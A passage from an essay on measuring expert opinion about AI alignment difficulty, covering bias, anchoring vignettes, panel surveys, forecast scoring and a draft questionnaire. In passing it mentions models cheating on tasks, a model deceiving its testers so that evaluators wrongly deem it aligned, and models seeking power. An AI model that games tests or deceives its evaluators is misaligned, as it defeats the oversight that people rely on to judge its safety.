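A pollster worried about bias could exclude everyone who works on alignment, but would then lose the people who know most about it. Leike could follow Anthropic's audits closely because he leads alignment research there, so his knowledge and his stake come from the same job. If Field had left out the safety researchers, most of the remaining respondents would have been academics, 63% of whom had at most heard of scalable oversight.

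Concern can also result from evidence, as when someone studies deceptive models, becomes alarmed and changes career. Excluding that person while keeping colleagues who saw the same evidence and weren't alarmed would bias the poll towards optimism.

Readers can allow for a respondent's interests instead. Suppose a company researcher would call alignment results encouraging 90% of the time when they are and 60% of the time when they aren't. Hearing this researcher say so should multiply our odds that the results are encouraging by 0.9/0.6 = 1.5. Suppose another researcher, whose funding depends on people being worried, would call the results encouraging 50% of the time when they are and 10% of the time when they aren't. The same statement should then multiply the odds by 5. By this reasoning, Garriga-Alonso's optimism is harder to attribute to self-interest than Leike's, because Garriga-Alonso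 gave up a safety job because of it, while optimism about alignment suits Leike's employer.

To make such adjustments, readers need results broken down by employer, role and year of entry into the field. But in a group as small as Field's seven safety researchers, an employer and a start date could be enough to identify someone, and people who expect colleagues to recognise their answers may answer more cautiously.

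## Which lessons from the older polls carry over to alignment surveys

An alignment survey can copy some of the older polls' methods unchanged. Others need repair, and two don't work at all.

| Lesson from the older polls | Does it carry over? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the wording and answer options identical in each wave | Unchanged | Removing "don't know" can change a result whatever the subject |
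| Ask which way a problem will turn out separately from when | Unchanged | Experts can be sure of one and unsure of the other |
| Report answers by expertise | Unchanged | Experts and other respondents often disagree, and the mix changes between waves |
| Collect reasons | Unchanged | Reasons show how people read the question and what persuaded them |
| Ask for dates | With repair | "Alignment" covers several goals, so each date needs a named stage |
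| Treat consensus as evidence | With repair | Many researchers may rely on the same few sources |
| Ask for one date by which the problem is "solved" | Fails | Alignment has no agreed end point |
| Score the headline answer against the outcome | Fails | People can succeed by luck or fail through carelessness, so no event would show how hard alignment was |

Keeping a question's wording identical is awkward when the wording turns out to be bad. ESPAI's early waves showed that small differences in framing changed the answers, so AI Impacts kept every framing in later waves and assigned them at random. A pollster who has to replace a question can give half the respondents the old version and half the new one in one wave. If the old version averages 60 and the new one 52, the wording probably accounts for the 8-point difference, and readers can adjust for it when comparing later waves with earlier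 ones.

Written reasons help catch ambiguities. One reader told CaML that his answers to its alignment poll could range from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree" depending on the definitions. For example, he couldn't tell whether a statement about benchmarks becoming useless meant 90% of them or 99.9%. He suggested making each question precise enough for Metaculus, though he accepted that fewer people would then take part. Another participant, who had misread a question, hoped people's written reasons would show how they had understood it.

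### Repairing dates and consensus

To get useful dates, a pollster should name several stages and ask how likely each is ever to happen, and when it will happen if it does. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes how LEAP used this format for AGI. Panelists gave the probability that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, then the year they expected this, assuming it happens. The median expert answered 80% and 2050, with a 75% chance by 2065.

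An expert who gave exactly these answers would put the chance of AGI by 2050 at 0.8 × 50% = 40%. The overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional chance is 62.5%, in about 2057 if we interpolate linearly between 2050 and 2065. Reporting 2050 alone would make AGI look about seven years closer than this expert thinks it is. The same mistake would matter more for alignment if more respondents thought nobody would ever solve it.

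An alignment survey might ask when each of three stages will be reached. In the first, independent testers find public models cheating on fewer than 1 in 1,000 tasks. In the second, outside experts accept the alignment research of an AI working by itself. In the third, an AI far more capable than people does what its developers intend. Testers could check the cheating rate, but nobody yet knows how to check the third stage, so dates for it are opinions that a pollster can't score. Every date question should also state how much funding to assume, which the fusion surveys failed to do.

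A pollster can check whether a consensus depends on a shared source by asking respondents which one or two pieces of evidence influenced them most, then recalculating the change without everyone who named the most popular source. Suppose the average difficulty rating from 100 researchers has fallen by 6 points. The 45 who cite one company's audits lowered their ratings by an average of 12 points, while the other 55 lowered theirs by only 1.1. Almost all of the change depends on those audits. The audits may be excellent, but readers should examine them instead of counting the researchers. The check will miss influences that people don't notice, such as their colleagues' opinions.

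### Anchor questions

An anchor question asks respondents to rate a fixed, described case on the scale used for the real question. Social scientists call such cases anchoring vignettes. In 2004 Gary King and three colleagues reported on a survey that asked people in China and Mexico how much say they had in getting their government to address issues that interested them. Chinese respondents reported more say than Mexican respondents, although Mexico had competitive national elections and China did not. The respondents also rated imaginary people, such as a man who lacks clean drinking water, can't vote and suffers in silence. When King and his colleagues compared people's ratings of themselves with their ratings of these cases, the order reversed.

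For alignment, the pollster could describe two problems, one clearly easier than the other. In case A, developers must ensure that a shop's chatbot invents refund rules in no more than 1 in 1,000 conversations, and staff can check every conversation. In case B, developers must make an AI agent handle a company's payments for a year without ever hiding a mistake, and staff can check only 1 in 100 of its actions. Both descriptions should limit developers to methods published by the end of 2026. Otherwise new research could make the cases easier, and a lower rating would no longer show that people were using the scale differently.

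Respondents then rate both cases and alignment from 0 (trivial) to 100 (impossible). If someone rates case A at *a*, case B at *b* and alignment at *x*, the relative position of alignment is

(*x* − *a*) / (*b* − *a*).

Suppose a respondent answers *a* = 20, *b* = 80 and *x* = 70 in the first wave, then 10, 60 and 55 a year later. The rating for alignment has fallen by 15 points, but its relative position has risen from 50/60 = 0.83 to 45/50 = 0.90, so alignment looks slightly harder to this person than before, compared with the two cases. The formula assumes that people shift or stretch the whole scale evenly. Pollsters who doubt this can record only whether alignment comes below A, between A and B, or above B.

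Anchor questions work only if each person uses the scale the same way for the cases and the real question, and if everyone understands each case the same way. In 2011 Teresa Bago d'Uva and three colleagues tested these assumptions on older people in England who had rated their own physical and mental functioning. The team rejected both, although a weaker test did not reject consistent use of the scale for mental functioning. Some respondents also give both cases the same score or rank them in the wrong order, which makes the formula useless.

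A further difficulty with alignment is that someone who campaigns on the dangers of AI may exaggerate how hard the problem is, but has no reason to exaggerate how hard it is to fix a shop's chatbot. Their ratings of the anchors would look normal, so the exaggeration would look like a sincere belief.

### Asking the same people again

LEAP shows what running a panel involves. Murphy and colleagues invited experts policymakers would likely consult, including computer scientists, economists, employees of AI companies and policy researchers. The first three waves included 339 experts, 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public. About once a month, participants answer five or six questions and explain their answers in writing. Experts receive $2,000 for a full year, and accurate forecasts can win prizes.

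The experts who responded weren't typical of those invited. People with ties to effective altruism, a movement in which many members worry about AI, made up 28% of the first wave's experts but 14% of the invitation list. Employees of top AI labs made up 8% of the experts, compared with 18% of the list. Murphy and colleagues gave more weight to under-represented groups, and the results barely changed. This suggests that imbalances in the traits they recorded had little effect, but weighting can't correct for opinions they didn't know about.

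Dropouts can bias a panel too. The number of experts who completed the LEAP survey fell by 23% between the first and second waves, and by 4% between the second and third. A pollster can check for bias by comparing the first answers of those who left with the first answers of those who stayed.

A panel can also detect smaller changes than separate samples can. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of 25, and the correlation between a person's two ratings is *r*, the standard error of the average change among 200 panelists is

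25 × √(2(1 − *r*) / 200).

With *r* = 0.8, the standard error of the change in the panel is about 1.1 points. For two separate samples of 200 people, *r* is 0 and the standard error is 2.5 points. A real fall of 3 points would stand out in the panel but could easily be mistaken for chance in the separate samples.

Comparing each person's answers over time also shows changes that an average hides. In LEAP's first and eighth waves, nine months apart, panelists estimated how much AI would affect society by 2040, on a scale where level 8 is comparable to electricity and level 9 to agriculture. Among experts who answered both times, the mean rose from 7.86 to 8.06. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that 15% of participants had raised their estimates by more than one level, while 11% had lowered theirs by more than one.

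Belonging to a panel may change people's views. LEAP's organisers planned to let participants compare their forecasts with other people's, which may make the forecasts more accurate but less independent. A pollster can look for such effects by adding new respondents in each wave and comparing their answers with those of panelists who have similar backgrounds.

### Questions that time will settle

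Because no outcome can settle the headline question, the survey also needs forecasts of measurable results. Each should specify a class of model, a test, a threshold, a date and a judge. One question could be, "By 31 December 2027, will an independent laboratory report that the most capable public model from each of the three largest AI companies cheated on fewer than 1% of a fixed set of 1,000 tasks?" The laboratory would have to keep the tasks secret, and the rule for judging the forecast should cover what happens if a company refuses the test.

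A resolution rule can exclude events that many people would count. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), LEAP's median expert gave a 50% chance that by 2030 the US, UK or EU would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds. On 12 June 2026, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. The suspension didn't count because Anthropic had already released the models. The institute had set this rule before anyone knew what would happen.

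Respondents get their best expected Brier score by stating their real beliefs. Suppose an expert thinks an event is 70% likely. If she says 70%, her expected score is

0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21.

If she says 90% to look more confident, her expected score is 0.7 × 0.1² + 0.3 × 0.9² = 0.25, which is worse because lower scores are better.

However, you can't tell from a handful of questions which of two similar forecasters is better. Suppose certain events happen 70% of the time, and one expert always says 70% while another says 60%. The first expert's Brier score is better by an average of only 0.01 per question, with a standard deviation of about 0.09. About 340 independent questions are needed for the average advantage to reach twice its standard error. If the experts instead say 90% and 30%, and the true rate is 90%, about four questions are enough. A short alignment survey should therefore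 cover results that optimists and pessimists predict very differently.

### When the panel is the judge

No measurement can settle LEAP's question about what share of the panel will pick a slow, moderate or rapid scenario as the best match at the end of 2030, because each scenario combines many abilities. In the slow scenario, for instance, scientific breakthroughs remain almost entirely human work and some household robots can load a dishwasher. AI's proofs of 2026 have already gone beyond the first of these descriptions, so panelists in 2030 may have to weigh AI's progress in mathematics against its progress in household tasks.

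The forum writer titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, distinguishes three quantities that readers and respondents could easily confuse: the probability of rapid progress, the probability that "rapid" will be the panel's most common answer, and the share of panelists who will choose it. LEAP asked for the share. Let *p* be a respondent's probability that progress will be rapid. Let *s*₁ be the share they expect to choose "rapid" if it is, and *s*₀ the share they expect to choose it if it isn't. Under LEAP's scoring, which penalises the squared error, the best answer is

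*F* = *p* *s*₁ + (1 − *p*) *s*₀.

With *p* = 23%, *s*₁ = 90% and *s*₀ = 20%, the best answer is 36%, well above the respondent's real probability of rapid progress.

Readers who know only *F* can't recover *p*. The average expert answered 23%. Someone who gave that answer while expecting *s*₁ = 90% and *s*₀ = 20% would believe that rapid progress is only 4% likely. With *s*₁ = 80% and *s*₀ = 5%, the same answer implies 24%. It is also unclear how many people reasoned this way. The question was three and a half pages long, and the superforecaster David Mathers said he had misread it.

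Ezra Karger, one of LEAP's authors, defended the format on the grounds that anyone can count the panel's votes in 2030, even if people still disagree about whether progress was rapid. He also imagined a panelist, Bob, who will say "rapid" whatever happens. Bob's prediction of what his peers will say could still be useful, and researchers can reward him if it is accurate. titotal replied that one number can't separate Bob's view of AI from his view of the panel, and proposed asking for both. This seems right, since the extra question adds little work and *p* is what most readers want to know.

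LEAP's later AGI question was also about the panel's verdict, although the institute summarised the result as most experts expecting AGI before 2100. Equating the verdict with the arrival of AGI may do less harm here. AGI was defined fairly precisely in the question, so the panel's verdict should match the facts more closely than a choice between three long stories would.

Predicting other people's answers can work very well. Surveys before American presidential elections from 1952 to 2008 asked people both how they would vote and who they thought would win their state. In 77 state races the answers to the two questions favored different candidates, and the expected winner won 60 of them. But a panel's vote doesn't decide whether a model is safe the way votes decide an election. If a model deceives its testers, the whole panel could wrongly agree that it is aligned, and everyone who predicted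 that verdict would still score very well.

When no measurement exists, a later verdict can still be the best substitute, provided that the judges will have better evidence than anyone has now and little stake in the result. For example, a panel could judge in 2028 whether an audit of a 2026 model had missed serious faults, because two years of use would probably have exposed many of them. If later judges won't know the answer either, forecasters can be scored on how well they predict one another's judgments. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* explores this method, called reciprocal scoring. It rewards careful thought, but it also rewards forecasters for sharing the same mistake.

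### A draft survey for two waves

The following survey has eight questions and would go to the same 200 people twice, a year apart, with some new respondents added the second time.

| | Question | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | How hard will it be to make AI systems reliably pursue what their developers intend? (0 to 100, or "don't know") | Headline rating |
| 2 | How hard are case A and case B on the same scale? | Detecting changes in how people use the scale |
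| 3 | With today's methods, how likely is it that developers could make the AI described here do what they intend in 99.9% of its actions? | Measuring progress on a fixed target |
| 4 | How likely is the same success for the most capable AI system that exists today? | Following the moving target |
| 5 | How likely is each of these three stages ever to happen, and if it does, when? | Separating direction from date |
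| 6 | How likely is each of these four measurable results by the end of next year? | Scoring forecasts |
| 7 | Which definition of alignment did you have in mind, why did you choose your rating, and which one or two sources influenced it most? | Finding changes in meaning and shared sources |
| 8 | How much have you thought about alignment, who employs you, and when did you enter the field? | Finding changes in who answers |

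Question 3 would describe an AI with a 100-hour time horizon, its uses and the checks on its work. This description stays the same in both waves, while "today's methods" can improve between them. Question 8 can borrow ESPAI's five options for how much thought people have given a subject, because each comes with an example. The examples run from "I can't remember thinking about this" to "This has been a particular interest of mine".

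Expectations about capability can strongly affect other answers. LEAP asked experts how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of people by 2100. The median answer was 2% if AI progresses slowly up to 2030 and 10% if it progresses rapidly. An expert who gave both answers could substantially raise their overall estimate just by coming to expect faster progress.

### Reading a fall from 70 to 60

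Suppose the headline rating falls from 70 to 60, so alignment seems to have become easier. The table gives invented results for three possible explanations.

| Invented results | First wave | Second wave: research progress | Second wave: changed target | Second wave: changed respondents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Headline rating, everyone | 70 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Headline rating, people who answered twice | 70 | 60 | 60 | 70 |
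| Cases A and B, people who answered twice | 20 and 80 | 20 and 80 | 20 and 80 | 20 and 80 |
| Success with the fixed AI, people who answered twice | 40% | 60% | 40% | 40% |
| Success with today's strongest AI, people who answered twice | 40% | 55% | 60% | 40% |

When the average difficulty rating falls from 70 to 60 between two surveys, analysts should first look at the people who answered both. If their average is still 70, new respondents caused the fall. This would happen if, for example, 100 people answered both surveys and 100 newcomers gave an average rating of 50.

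If the same people did lower their ratings, the next step is to check whether their ratings for the anchors, A and B, also changed. Here they didn't, so the respondents seem to be using the scale as before. If the ratings for A and B had also fallen by 10 points each, alignment's relative position would have stayed at 50/60 = 0.83, and the lower headline rating would probably reflect a response shift.

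Asking about a fixed AI helps separate research progress from a change in the kind of AI being aligned. If experts now think developers are more likely to succeed with the same system, they believe methods have improved. If their answer for the fixed AI stays at 40% while their answer for today's strongest AI rises to 60%, they probably think companies have switched to a kind of AI that is easier to align. This would also be good news, but the gain could disappear if companies switched back.

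These answers still measure only what experts believe, so the survey also includes measurable results. If the median respondent had given a 30% chance that cheating would fall below 1%, and it did, that would support the belief that methods have improved, at least against cheating. If cheating rose instead, the pollster should look at the sources in question 7, because many respondents may have relied on one optimistic essay. Question 7 would also show whether fewer people had superintelligence in mind in the second wave, which alone could lower the headline rating.

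Real results would probably be mixed. The 100 remaining panelists might fall from 70 to 66 while 100 newcomers average 54, which again gives an overall average of 60. Only the panelists' 4-point fall could then reflect a change of mind, and the anchors and the fixed AI would help to explain only that fall.

### What next year's models can't tell us

A critic could accept this whole design and still object that good forecasts about next year's models may be no guide to systems that don't yet exist. The 2022 forecasting tournament supports this objection, since its scores could not show whose long-term views to trust. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and domain experts did about equally well overall on the near-term questions. Yet *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*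 (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the experts were more pessimistic about the long run, especially about AI. Four months of discussion, with rewards for good arguments, barely changed either group's views.

The objection is especially serious for alignment if Irving is right about an abrupt change on the way to superintelligence, because even a perfect record of predicting weaker models would not show what happens after that change.

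The best reply is that short-range questions can test whether an expert's long-range view responds to evidence, even if they can't test whether the view is right. Suppose an expert sees a 40% chance that developers will align superintelligence. She thinks it is 60% likely that experiments by 2028 will find that training on long tasks rarely produces models that seek power. In that case she would raise her estimate to 50%, and otherwise she would lower it to 25%. Her answers are consistent, because

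0.6 × 50% + 0.4 × 25% = 40%.

Once the experiments are done, the next survey wave will show whether she changes her rating as she said she would. If she stays at 40% and can't point to other evidence that offsets the result, readers should not treat her rating as a measure of progress. METR (2025) tried a related method in a pilot survey with the Forecasting Research Institute. Eight experts and ten superforecasters predicted how far AI would accelerate and how it would affect society, under several hypothetical conditions.

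This makes long-range ratings more informative, but it may not bring experts' views much closer. In the eight-week project with worried experts and sceptics, the two groups' estimates of the probability of existential catastrophe from AI were about 20 percentage points apart. They looked for questions that would be resolved by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds most. Learning the answer to one of the best questions they found would narrow the gap by only about 1 point on average.
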